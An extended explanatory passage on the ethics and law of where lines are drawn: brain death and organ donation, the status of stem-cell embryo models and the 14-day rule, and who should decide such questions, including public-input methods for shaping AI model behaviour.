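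The Council proposed that an organism is alive as long as it works to get what it needs from its surroundings. Breathing is the main example, because it involves both a need for air and a drive to take it in. A conscious patient who can't breathe without a ventilator is also alive, since she is still aware of the world and responds to it. A brain-dead patient neither breathes nor responds. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* points out that the Council kept the rule but changed its justification.

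It's fine to look for a better reason for a sound conclusion, but this one has trouble with the same cases. The boy's body absorbed food and fought off infections, which looks like dealing with its surroundings. The Council could reply that he didn't feel hunger or try to eat, but a plant doesn't feel hunger either, and it is alive. If the Council is mainly concerned with awareness and the drive to breathe, it has described well what brain-dead patients lack, but it hasn't shown that an organism must have these abilities to be alive. *A survey of American neurologists about brain death* makes the general point that restating the test for brain death doesn't explain why someone who meets it is dead.

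### Biological fact or legal fiction

Truog and two other bioethicists, Seema Shah and Franklin Miller, have proposed that brain death is a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for a practical purpose although it isn't. They compare it to legal blindness. The law may count someone who can see a little as blind because she needs the same help as people who see nothing. In their view, brain-dead patients are biologically alive, but the law treats them as dead so that doctors can stop treatment and surgeons can take their organs. Truog and his colleagues think these practices are mostly ethical and that officials should admit the fiction.

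The fiction is useful because of the "dead donor rule", which forbids surgeons from taking vital organs from living patients. If brain-dead patients are alive, a country has to give up most of these transplants, change the rule, or keep calling the donors dead. Truog and his colleagues regard an acknowledged fiction as second best to openly changing the rule, which would be more honest but very difficult.

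Everyone understands that the legal definition of blindness draws a convenient line, so nobody is misled when a legally blind person reads a large sign. But families who agree to donate a relative's organs usually believe that the relative has really died, and some would refuse if they thought otherwise. The Commission wanted its statute to reflect what people mean by death and not be "a mere legal fiction".

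According to the opposing view, death is a biological event, and doctors discover when it happens. This explains how a whole society can be mistaken about death, as people were when they buried someone alive. But the view needs a biological account of what an organism is, and *How many ways can you die?* argues that there are several biological concepts of an organism, and therefore several kinds of biological death. A body might then stop being an organism in one sense while remaining one in another.

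Shewmon's cases show brain-dead bodies healing and growing, which makes it hard to deny that such a body can be a living organism in at least one ordinary sense. On that point, Truog and his colleagues have the better case. But their argument that the law is a fiction works only if "dead" in the law has to mean the death of an organism. *When does life end?* proposes that what matters in medicine is the permanent loss of the capacity to have interests. On that definition, correctly diagnosed brain-dead patients are dead, and the law is not a fiction.

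The drawback of this definition is that it counts more people as dead. *Death as the extinction of the source of value*, which defines death as the loss of moral status, discusses Veronica, who is in a persistent vegetative state, and Daniel, who has lost most of his mind but can still feel. It calls Veronica "morally dead" but counts Daniel as alive because he can still find things good or bad. Someone who thinks Veronica is alive may agree with every medical statement about her but disagree about whether a breathing body without a mind deserves the legal protection given to the living. No examination of Veronica could settle that disagreement.

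### One rule or several

If the line is partly a choice, people could make that choice for themselves. The Commission considered and rejected a "conscience clause", which would have let patients or their families choose a definition. It argued that whether someone is dead also affects other people and the state. Suppose a man shoots someone in the head, and the victim loses all brain function but stays on a ventilator. If the victim's beliefs determined when he died, they might also determine whether prosecutors could charge the man with murder.

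New Jersey allowed an exception anyway. Since 1991, doctors there have had to wait until the heart stops if declaring someone dead by brain tests would violate the person's religious beliefs. California, New York and Illinois require hospitals to accommodate such beliefs in some way, but the patient is still legally dead. McMath was therefore legally dead in one state and alive in another, the sort of confusion the Commission had warned about. But the exemption let her family act on their beliefs without making anyone else accept them. An English court made no such exception for a patient known as Child A, whose family had also objected on religious grounds.

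Japan linked the definition of death to organ donation. Under its 1997 law, doctors could declare a patient dead by brain tests only if the patient had agreed in writing both to this and to donating organs, and the family didn't object. Since 2010, the family has been able to agree if the patient left no refusal. So a patient who is going to be a donor may be legally dead while another with the same injury is legally alive. This protects people who reject brain death, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a patient's death is determined independently of surgeons' plans to take organs. A similar concern led the American drafters to keep their Act separate from the law on donation.

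The philosopher Robert Veatch proposed a more general system. The law would set a default definition of death, and people could choose another in advance, ranging from loss of circulation to loss of higher-brain function. Nobody could choose a definition that counted conscious people as dead or decaying bodies as alive. *Death pluralism* (2023) revived the idea. Its version treats people with different convictions more fairly than New Jersey's law, which helps only those who want death declared later and have a religious reason.

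The main difficulty with letting people choose their own definition of death, as the Commission identified, is that a death has consequences for other people. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by separating some of the consequences from that choice. A prosecutor could use the standard definition whatever the victim had chosen, and an insurer could pay for a ventilator for a limited time. The Commission took a step in this direction by letting hospitals keep a body on a ventilator for some hours after death for the family's sake. But the choice means less as lawmakers separate more consequences from it.

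Some parents have begun to contest the tests instead. *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (Ma, 2026) reported in June that the parents of Annelise Camp, a two-year-old who had nearly drowned, were suing to stop Texas Children's Hospital from testing whether she was brain-dead. Under Texas law, the hospital may withdraw support once doctors declare a patient brain-dead. *Informed consent for the diagnosis of brain death* had earlier asked what would have happened if McMath's family had been able to refuse the tests. Refusal gives parents some of the protection of New Jersey's law without changing the definition of death. It also means nobody learns how badly the child's brain is injured, which parents who accept brain death would want to know.

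### Restarting the blood after death

The newest dispute is about the Act's other standard, which is based on the heart. Many donors are patients who still have some brain function but no hope of a meaningful recovery. Their families decide to end treatment, the heart stops, and doctors declare death a few minutes later. Doctors might still be able to restart the heart at that point, but nobody will try. The loss of circulation is therefore "permanent" (it won't be reversed) but perhaps not "irreversible" (it couldn't be reversed). The 2023 draft offered both words because the drafters disagreed about which to use.

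In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), surgeons use a pump to restore blood flow to the donor's organs so that the organs don't deteriorate. They also clamp the vessels to the head to keep blood out of the brain. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist, told NPR in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that NRP takes organs "from people who are no longer dead", because death by the circulatory standard means that nobody will try to restore circulation.

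Supporters answer that the surgeons are preserving organs, not reviving a patient. AOPO, the association of organisations that recover organs, stresses in *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026) that death is declared before the procedure begins, by the patient's own medical team, which has no part in the donation. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), says the method saves lives. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about 12 die each day for lack of one.

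Part of this dispute concerns safety. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon, told NPR that teams had seen signs of life in some donors when blood reached the brain. HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* refers to a November 2025 safety notice about the same risk. On 6 November 2026, the board of the national transplant network approved the first national policy, which takes effect on 6 December. It requires surgeons to cut openings in the clamped vessels so that any blood that gets past the clamp drains before it reaches the brain. Morgan doubts this adds much protection, since most surgeons already do it.

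Ross's objection would stand even if the clamp kept all blood out of the brain. If the donor is dead because her circulation has stopped, the pump seems to undo her death. If she is dead because her brain has stopped working, it matters that the surgeons are deliberately keeping blood out of it. Supporters could reply that her brain was never going to receive blood again once her family had decided to end treatment. That is a good reason to think the clamp deprives her of nothing, but it is also a reason to allow donation before death, which the dead donor rule forbids.

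Other doctors would rather change the definition. In July 2025, Sandeep Jauhar, Snehal Patel and Deane Smith proposed in The New York Times that brain death should include irreversible coma in patients on life support, partly because donor organs are scarce. The Harvard committee gave the same reason in 1968, but the patients it defined as dead couldn't breathe on their own. The new proposal would include some patients who could breathe for a time without a ventilator, as Quinlan did for years, and their families would have to accept that they were already dead.

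## Embryo models and altered beings: what counts as human

The disputes about brain death concern when someone loses the legal protection of the living. By growing embryo-like structures from stem cells, scientists have raised a similar question about when that protection begins. People use "Is it human?" to ask which species something belongs to, how much it matters morally, and what the law allows others to do to it, so biology alone can't answer the question.

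### One altered woman

Suppose technicians heavily edit the genes of several hundred embryos, and one of these embryos grows up to be a woman called Ada. She has 48 chromosomes instead of the usual 46, sees ultraviolet light and remembers everything she reads. She and the others can have children with one another but not with anyone else.

Biologists define a species in several ways. If a species is a group whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, Ada belongs to a new one. If it is a branch of the family tree, she may still be human, because all her ancestors were. Biologists who disagree about which definition to use can still agree about every one of her genes.

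Her moral status seems much clearer. She feels pain, makes plans and loves her parents, so on most accounts she matters as much as anyone else.

The law gives a third set of answers. In Australia, the embryo Ada grew from would count as a human embryo, because the legal definition includes embryos with an "altered human nuclear genome". In Britain, placing that embryo in a woman would have been a crime, because technicians had altered its DNA. Neither rule determines Ada's rights as an adult. If a statute protects "human beings" without defining the term, a court could decide that it protects her, whatever biologists conclude about her species.

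An ordinary two-day-old embryo in a laboratory is almost the opposite case from Ada. Nobody doubts its species, but people disagree deeply about its moral status, and British law lets licensed researchers experiment on it.

### What embryo models are

Pluripotent stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. Under the right conditions, they assemble themselves into structures that resemble an early embryo, called stem cell-based embryo models. A "blastoid" resembles a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that an embryo forms about five days after fertilisation. A "gastruloid" resembles parts of an embryo during gastrulation, when its cells form the three layers that give rise to all the organs.

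British researchers who work on embryo models voluntarily follow Cambridge Reproduction's *Code of Practice* (2024), which lists several differences between the models and embryos. Models don't come directly from an egg and a sperm, and they skip the first five days of development. They may then develop at a different speed or in a different order, and their genes behave somewhat differently. Scientists can also make many genetically identical models, which makes them useful for testing drugs.

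In *Stem cell-based embryo models*, Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025) hold that no current model is biologically equivalent to an embryo, but they also report rapid progress. Models made from mouse cells have begun to form a heart, and some human blastoids have shown organised development when grown in the laboratory for up to 21 days.

Whether a human embryo model could ever become a baby is a factual question that nobody can yet answer. The obvious test would be to put one in a womb, which the British code forbids. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, argue that results from animal experiments shouldn't be decisive, because implantation and the placenta differ between species. Regulators therefore have to classify the models without knowing what they could become.

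### Origin or potential

A legal definition based on origin might say that an embryo is whatever results when a sperm fertilises an egg. This is easy to apply, but it includes fertilised eggs that could never develop. It also leaves out clones, made by moving the nucleus of a body cell into an egg, even if a clone could become a child. A definition based on potential avoids both problems, but it requires predicting how far an embryo could develop, and lawmakers have to choose how far is enough.

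| Law | What counts as an embryo | Embryo models |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2002 | The product of fertilisation, or of another process that starts organised development and could reach about day 15 | Some count |
| Britain, 1990 | A "live human embryo", with little further detail | Probably none count yet |
| Netherlands, 2002 | Cells with the potential to develop into a human being | Unclear |
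| Netherlands, 2026 bill | The product of a natural egg and sperm, or anything with a human genome that could reasonably be expected to gain the same essential functions by the end of gastrulation | Sufficiently complete ones count |

Australia had to apply its definition early. In 2020, the Polo Laboratory at Monash University reprogrammed adult skin cells into blastoids, which it called iBlastoids. The laboratory contacted the national regulator that June and stopped making iBlastoids in July. *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023) reports that the regulator decided in October 2020 that iBlastoids were human embryos under the Act. Two years later, the laboratory received a licence to make more.

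In 2023, the same regulator considered a gastruloid and decided the opposite, because the structure lacked some of the cells that form supporting tissues such as the placenta. The NHMRC, the regulator's parent research council, explains that the regulator interpreted "organised development" in line with the purpose of the Act, and that this interpretation serves the public good by allowing research on incomplete models. So the regulator's reading of a biological phrase depended partly on a view about which research is worth allowing.

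Judges have disagreed about what matters in defining an embryo. In 2003, Britain's highest court ruled on whether an earlier version of the law covered clones. Lord Millett emphasised an embryo's capacity to become a foetus and eventually a human being, while other judges emphasised Parliament's aim of regulating embryology strictly. The British code concludes that courts would probably not count today's embryo models as embryos. If scientists came to believe that a model could very likely develop fully in a womb, then under the code they should call it an embryo and treat it as one.

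The Health Council of the Netherlands was more cautious in *The 14-day rule in the Dutch Embryo Act* (2023). It proposed calling complete models "non-conventional embryos" and considered them morally equivalent to ordinary embryos as long as nobody can rule out that they could become a person. The British code protects a model only once this is very likely. The two bodies had much the same evidence but differ over whether it is worse to treat an embryo as laboratory material or to restrict useful research on something that could never have become a child.

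The Dutch government's bill, *Wijziging van de Embryowet naar aanleiding van de derde wetsevaluatie* (2026), reached the Senate in June 2026. It would let scientists create stem-cell embryos for research, although Dutch law forbids them to create ordinary embryos for that purpose. Bikker and van Dijk (2026), two members of parliament, proposed an amendment to remove this exception, but the bill still contains it. A separate bill before the Senate would lift the ban on creating ordinary embryos for research. If the Health Council is right that the two kinds are morally equivalent, letting scientists create only one of them is hard to justify. Supporters of the exception would need to explain why fertilisation matters morally.

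### Regulating models without calling them embryos

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines influence research worldwide, has tried to rely less on such verdicts. In 2021, it divided embryo models into "integrated" ones, which contained all the main supporting tissues and needed specialist review, and "non-integrated" ones, which researchers usually only had to report. But scientists later found that models missing some of these tissues could still develop complex structures.

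The ISSCR (2025) therefore dropped the distinction. Every three-dimensional human embryo model now needs a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. The society also repeated its ban on putting a model in a womb and added a ban on growing one outside the body to the point where it might survive. Clark and colleagues, whose proposals led to these changes, recommended stricter review for more complex models.

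This lets a committee regulate a model without deciding whether it is an embryo, but the committee must still decide whether it is an embryo model. Lewis and Holm think the answer is clearly yes for a blastoid and no for a ball of placental cells. The hard cases are incomplete structures that still form a head-to-tail axis, and the guidelines give no criteria for these. Lewis and Holm also complain that the ISSCR doesn't explain which ethical principles justify its limits.

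### How fourteen days became the limit

In 1982, the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research. In its 1984 report, the committee concluded that the embryo "ought to have a special status", but did not treat it as a person from conception. It recommended allowing research only under licence and only up to the fourteenth day after fertilisation (Hansard, 1984).

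This limit was based on the primitive streak, a band of cells that appears on about day 15, when gastrulation starts. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, traces the choice to a meeting on 9 November 1983. Until around the time the streak appears, an embryo can split into identical twins, so some people think there isn't yet one definite individual to protect.

Warnock had practical reasons for turning the marker into a number. According to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, she thought a law needed certainty to succeed, and that everyone could count days and check that researchers had kept to the limit. In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (Warnock, 1985), she added that it was no use recommending something that Parliament would never pass or that nobody could enforce.

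The resulting Act of 1990 forbids researchers from keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears. It treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, even if the embryo is developing slowly and no streak is visible.

Counting days doesn't work well for embryo models, because they have no day of fertilisation. Australia uses the stage of development instead. The Dutch bill starts the count when the stem cells begin to organise themselves, and subtracts the developmental age they have already reached from the 14-day limit. A model that starts at the equivalent of a five-day-old embryo could therefore grow for nine more days. The British code sets no common limit. Under it, a committee is asked to approve the shortest time each experiment needs.

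### Moving the line

When Britain and the Netherlands adopted the 14-day limit, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for anywhere near that long. Scientists have since reached the limit and asked for more time. The ISSCR withdrew its support for the rule in 2021, as *Comparison of the 2021 International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines* notes.

The Health Council of the Netherlands could not find a better limit based on the embryo's moral status alone. It considered the end of twinning and the start of blood circulation and brain function, and thought all of them mattered but none gave a clear limit. The ability to feel pain would give one, but it develops much later. The council recommended 28 days mainly because the third and fourth weeks are the most useful to study, and because researchers can study later stages using tissue from abortions. Progress Educational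 Trust's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads* reports that the government will not respond until after a public dialogue, which it expects to hold in 2027.

In December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. This would let scientists watch the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project. The recommendation doesn't change the law, so the British limit is still 14 days.

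Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, criticised the proposal in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She asked whether the old rule had ever been a moral constraint, since it hardly restricted anyone when Parliament adopted it and scientists wanted to change it once it began to restrict them. She also pointed out that the scientists who promise medical benefits have the most to gain from the change.

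People can check some of those promises against what earlier embryo research delivered. Her other point is harder to answer. A speed limit can be useful even though nothing special happens at 30 miles an hour, but it protects nobody if officials raise it whenever cars get faster. Supporters of a longer limit should therefore explain what would make them refuse the next extension.

### Does belonging to the human species matter?

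The philosopher Peter Singer argues that species membership has no moral weight in itself. Pain is bad because of how it feels, and he thinks giving it less weight because of the sufferer's species is like giving it less weight because of their race. Ada's case supports him, because if species mattered in itself, the importance of her suffering could depend on whether biologists define a species by breeding or by ancestry.

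The main difficulty for this view is that newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities reason and plan less well than some animals, yet most people believe both groups deserve the same protection as any other human being. Singer can give equal weight to their pain, but he has more trouble explaining why killing them would be as wrong as killing an adult who has plans for the future.

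Bernard Williams gave perhaps the best defence of the opposite view. He thought we have reason to care about one another because we are human, much as people have reason to care about their own families, but he did not claim that humans are important to the universe. If wise and kindly aliens concluded that the world would be better without us, Williams thought it would be reasonable to ask a human who agreed with them, "Whose side are you on?" On his view, a baby is one of us whatever she can do.

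Critics reply that racists could appeal to loyalty in the same way. Williams answered that racists usually feel they need a further reason, such as a false claim about intelligence, whereas "she's a human being" is a reason people give openly and understand at once. This describes our habits well but doesn't show that they are right. Loyalty may also justify less than Williams needs, since a father may rescue his own child first but can't conclude that another child's pain matters less.

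Either view can justify protecting Ada. Singer would point to what she can feel and think, and Williams could treat her as one of us because she has human parents and grew up among human beings.

Singer and Williams may disagree about chimeras, creatures whose cells come from more than one species. A pig with a kidney grown from human cells would presumably have an ordinary pig's mind. But suppose human cells formed much of its brain and it began to talk. Singer would give its interests the same weight as similar interests of ours. Williams would first have to decide whether it was one of us, and loyalty to fellow humans gives him no clear way to decide. Some bioethicists oppose making such creatures because they think it would blur the moral boundary between people and animals. A better objection is that we might badly mistreat one before we understood what it could feel.

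The rules on chimeras vary too. Australia makes it an offence to create a chimeric embryo, while the ISSCR's guidelines normally only require researchers who grow one in a laboratory to report it.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama raises a further worry about radical enhancement. He thinks equal rights rest on a nature that all humans share, so changing some people's nature could undermine everyone's equality. People like Ada might regard the rest of us as inferior. That would be a good reason to control enhancement, but it doesn't show that Ada has lost anything that gave her rights. People already differ greatly in ability without having different basic rights.

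Enhancement could also happen too gradually for anyone to notice a boundary. If parents edited their children's genes slightly in every generation, all children would belong to the same species as their parents, yet after a thousand years their descendants might be unable to have children with people like us. Someone who mainly wants there to be people who love one another and enjoy their lives could be content with that future, but someone who hopes people will go on having bodies and lives like ours might think humanity had ended, even if everyone alive were descended from us.

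## Who should draw the line: commissions, the public or the people affected

Lawmakers and hospitals can't wait for philosophers to agree on whether a copied patient has survived. Somebody has to adopt a rule, and people who disagree with it will have to live under it. A rule is legitimate if those people have good reason to accept it for now, even though they think it is wrong.

When experts can find the answer to a question, such as whether a bone is broken, people should accept their ruling because it is probably right. If the facts leave the question open, the reasons for accepting a ruling have to come from who made it and how. In 1997, Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed conditions for American health insurers that refuse to pay for certain treatments. The insurer should publish its decisions and reasons, rely only on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and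 let patients appeal. Someone also has to make sure that the insurer meets these conditions. A patient who loses can then see why, and what evidence might change the decision. But the conditions don't determine who should decide, because a commission, a parliament and a company could all meet them.

### Where expertise ends

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments even when they answer ordinary factual questions. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

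Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the probability is correct. In 2000, Heather Douglas showed that the problem starts earlier. In research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant, pathologists who examined slides of rats' livers disagreed about which growths were cancerous. A pathologist who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm may call a borderline growth cancer, and the final probability will depend on that choice. Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to take the place of evidence.

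The same thing would happen with copying. Suppose engineers have a test for whether a scan has preserved a patient's memories. A low pass mark will let through some copies that have lost some childhood memories, and a high one will reject some good copies. The engineers can measure how often each mistake happens at every pass mark. They have no special knowledge of which mistake is worse, so they should report both rates and let somebody else choose the mark.

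Anna Alexandrova describes a further way values enter science. She calls a claim "mixed" if it states an ordinary relation between things but defines at least one of them by a value judgment. "Long commutes lower well-being" is a mixed claim, because researchers can measure how commuters feel but must also decide whether well-being consists of feelings. "Plan B causes no deaths" is mixed in much the same way. Alexandrova accepts such claims but wants scientists to state the value judgment, find out whether anyone disputes it, and consult the people concerned if someone does.

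Experts can also show that an argument for a definition rests on a mistake, as Alan Shewmon did with the defence of brain death by the President's Commission. But more than one definition may remain after experts have ruled out the bad arguments, and their training gives them no special right to choose between the remaining definitions.

### Expert commissions

A commission can spend years on a question, hear from people on every side, and write consistent rules. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research, which the Warnock committee recommended in 1984, is still British law. The best objection to commissions is that knowing a lot about embryos or ethics doesn't entitle anyone to choose values for everybody else. Members may not notice that they are choosing values, as when the Harvard committee treated the definition of death as a purely medical matter.

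A commission in Oregon had to make its choices openly. After a 1989 state law, it ranked hundreds of treatments so the state could decide which ones to fund for poor patients. It started with a formula that combined costs, doctors' estimates of the results, and a telephone survey in which about a thousand residents rated how bad various symptoms would be. The 1990 draft list put caps for damaged teeth just above surgery for appendicitis, even though untreated appendicitis can kill. Caps ranked well because they are cheap and the formula compared benefits with costs.

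The commission then reordered the list, largely by its own judgment. It was surely right about appendicitis, and a committee is safer than a formula alone because its members can recognise an absurd result. But the members' corrections depended on their own views about how much saving a life should count, and the residents had not chosen them to impose those views. A commission is therefore better at preparing a choice than at making it. Similarly, the President's Commission wanted the public to choose the general standard for death and doctors to choose the tests.

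### Parliaments and citizens' assemblies

The best reason to let elected politicians decide is that voters can remove them if they make a bad rule. But politicians may avoid a question that could lose them votes, and few have time to study it. A citizens' assembly is meant to help with both problems. The organisers choose ordinary people by lot, much as courts choose juries, and give them time to hear evidence and discuss it.

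Ireland used a citizens' assembly to reconsider abortion, where people also disagree about what counts as a person. Since 1983, the constitution had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens, chaired by a judge, met over five weekends to discuss the clause. In the end, 64 per cent voted to make abortion lawful whatever the woman's reasons, though most of them wanted a time limit. In a referendum in May 2018, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the clause. Many commentators had thought the public would never go as far as the assembly.

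This case suggests that ordinary people can deal with a very divisive question, though one case can't prove that assemblies predict what everyone else would conclude. The referendum also gave the result an authority that 99 people could not have given it. The best objection is that neither vote settles the question for someone who believes that a foetus is a person. To them, a majority has voted to remove protection from a group that could not take part. Assemblies also have a weakness of their own, which is that the organisers choose the speakers and write the questions, and nobody can vote them out.

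### Letting each person choose

A patient facing the scanner has far more at stake than any voter. If reasonable people disagree about how much the body and the memories matter, it seems wrong for strangers to decide whether she goes in. New Jersey's religious exemption from brain death shows that a state can let some people use their own definition of death without adopting it for everyone.

However, most people never record a choice. Kuldeep Yadav and colleagues combined 150 studies in 2017 and estimated that about 37 per cent of American adults had completed an advance directive, a document about the care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. If equally few patients recorded their views on copying, someone else would have to write a default rule to decide for most of them.

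A choice can also be less free than it looks. If running a copy costs less than a year of treatment, an insurer might offer to pay only for the copy, and patients might come to feel selfish for asking to keep their bodies. The most serious objection is that other people, such as the patient's bank and her husband, have to act on her choice too. The President's Commission raised the same objection about death. If a community's practices settle who survives, as some theories hold, she couldn't decide alone even if nobody else minded.

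### Who counts as affected

The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that giving a say to everyone a decision affects, which seems fair, is circular. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. A vote on who may vote would itself need an earlier decision about who may take part. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

Swiss men faced a version of this problem when they voted on whether women should vote in national elections. About two-thirds voted no in 1959, and about two-thirds voted yes in 1971. Women were clearly affected, but they couldn't take part in either vote because their right to vote was the question being decided.

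With copies, people disagree even about whether leaving them out excludes anyone. Suppose a town has 10,000 ordinary voters and 1,000 copies, and holds a referendum on whether copies are persons. Among the ordinary voters, 4,800 vote yes and 5,200 vote no. If all the copies vote yes, the proposal passes by 5,800 to 5,200. If they can't vote, it fails. Someone has to decide whether copies can vote before the result is known, and either decision assumes an answer to the question on the ballot.

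Giving copies a vote raises further problems that giving Swiss women the vote did not. A company could start a thousand more copies the night before the referendum, or pause those it expected to vote against its wishes. The copies would also be an unusual sample, since most would come from people willing to be copied. And if copying is death, the people most affected are the patients the scanner killed, who can't vote.

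Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. He recognises that on many questions this would mean nearly everyone in the world. On the question of copies, it would also include beings that will exist only if the voters allow them to. A more practical approach is to hear from those affected without necessarily giving them a vote. An assembly can ask copies what they enjoy, what they fear and what they would lose if someone switched them off, without first deciding that they are persons. Their answers wouldn't settle whether they are the original patients, but the assembly could learn from them what is at stake if copies are persons of any kind.

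Officials can also count the votes with and without the copies' ballots. If the outcome is the same, nobody needs to solve the boundary problem for that referendum. If the outcomes differ, as they do in this town, there is a good case for choosing the rule that would be easier to undo. A town can give copies rights later if it has kept them running, but it can't restore a deleted copy.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

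AI companies face the boundary problem on a much larger scale, because one set of rules can affect users in nearly every country. Some companies have tried to find out what the public wants.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran one of the first such experiments using Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model is trained to favor responses that fit a written list of principles, its "constitution". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that training couldn't carry out, which left 275 statements.

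Software grouped participants who voted similarly, which produced two groups. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares, rather than simply picking the most popular statements. In effect, a statement needed a score of at least 0.723 to enter the constitution. If one group is twice as large as the other, a statement with 98 per cent support in the larger group and 70 per cent in the smaller has 89 per cent support overall, but scores only 0.69 and fails. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes.

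*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. This is only partly fair, because a smaller group can block what a larger one wants. But a minority has this protection only if its members vote alike on enough other statements to form a group. If a tenth of each group thought that copies were persons, the statement "Copies are not persons" would score 0.81 and pass. If the two groups disagreed sharply about copies, no statement about copies would pass, and the model would get no guidance on the subject.

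Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other using Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public emphasized objectivity and helping people with disabilities more. The two models did equally well at mathematics and language, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness. The margin was equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons out of 100 and was only just statistically significant.

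When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But on political questions the public's model more often declined to give an opinion than the other model did, so its answers were slightly less like those of Americans in every political group. People may want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

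Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that such principles are often too vague to guide a model. One principle from the public process was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with particular situations. Each of the 500 Americans they recruited chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.

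A chatbot then interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when answering the girl, and summarised this in a short "values card". One participant wanted to help her find wiser, more experienced people in her life, and another wanted to encourage her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. In all, 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card, including people who had started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

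Next, participants read stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and voted on whether that person had become wiser. When most of them agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To rank the values, the researchers used Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a vote counts for more if it comes from something that has many votes. A value that was common among women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top, although the researchers had not programmed the ranking to treat those women as experts.

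About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, even if others had ranked a different one as wiser. But GPT-4 wrote the stories they voted on, and a persuasive story may have swayed them. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the experiment measured what people thought of the process, not how it would change an AI.

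These people agreed about how to talk to a frightened girl, but not about whether a foetus is a person or whether the law should let her have an abortion. Similarly, people on both sides of the argument about copying might agree that an adviser should ask a patient about her family and her beliefs. That agreement would help a reporter that talks to patients, but it wouldn't give the planner a rule for counting deaths.

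OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 requests, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings. An OpenAI model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec and agreed with people about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

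The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI accepts that a different model might interpret it differently. All the participants could read English, and they judged each response without weighing it against other goals, such as protecting children. OpenAI's staff and its models turned the rankings into proposed changes. In an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October still barred erotica in most contexts, as well as political messages designed to manipulate particular people or groups.

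There may be good reasons for those limits. For example, participants who judged single responses couldn't see the danger of a million targeted political messages. But the company decided which reasons were good enough, so the survey was a consultation rather than a vote. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as one way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped, but people would have that control only if they could overrule the company.

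Surveys of this kind can also understate how much people disagree. In 2025, Lily Zhang and colleagues at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 leading language models did. If people are given nearly identical responses to rank, researchers can't learn from the rankings what those people disagree about. To find out what the public thinks about copying, researchers would have to write responses that a model might never produce by itself, such as a flat statement that every scanned patient is dead.

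### What the companies' rulebooks leave open

The best argument for letting AI companies draw the line is that they can't avoid drawing it. A model will respond in some way when a user asks whether a copy is alive, and the company that trained it can change that response in weeks, while a parliament may take years to act. A company also knows better than outsiders what its models can reliably do. The best objection is that the people who live under a company's rules didn't choose the company and can't remove it. The company may also profit from the answer, since a firm that charges for running copies will earn more if the public thinks of copying as survival.

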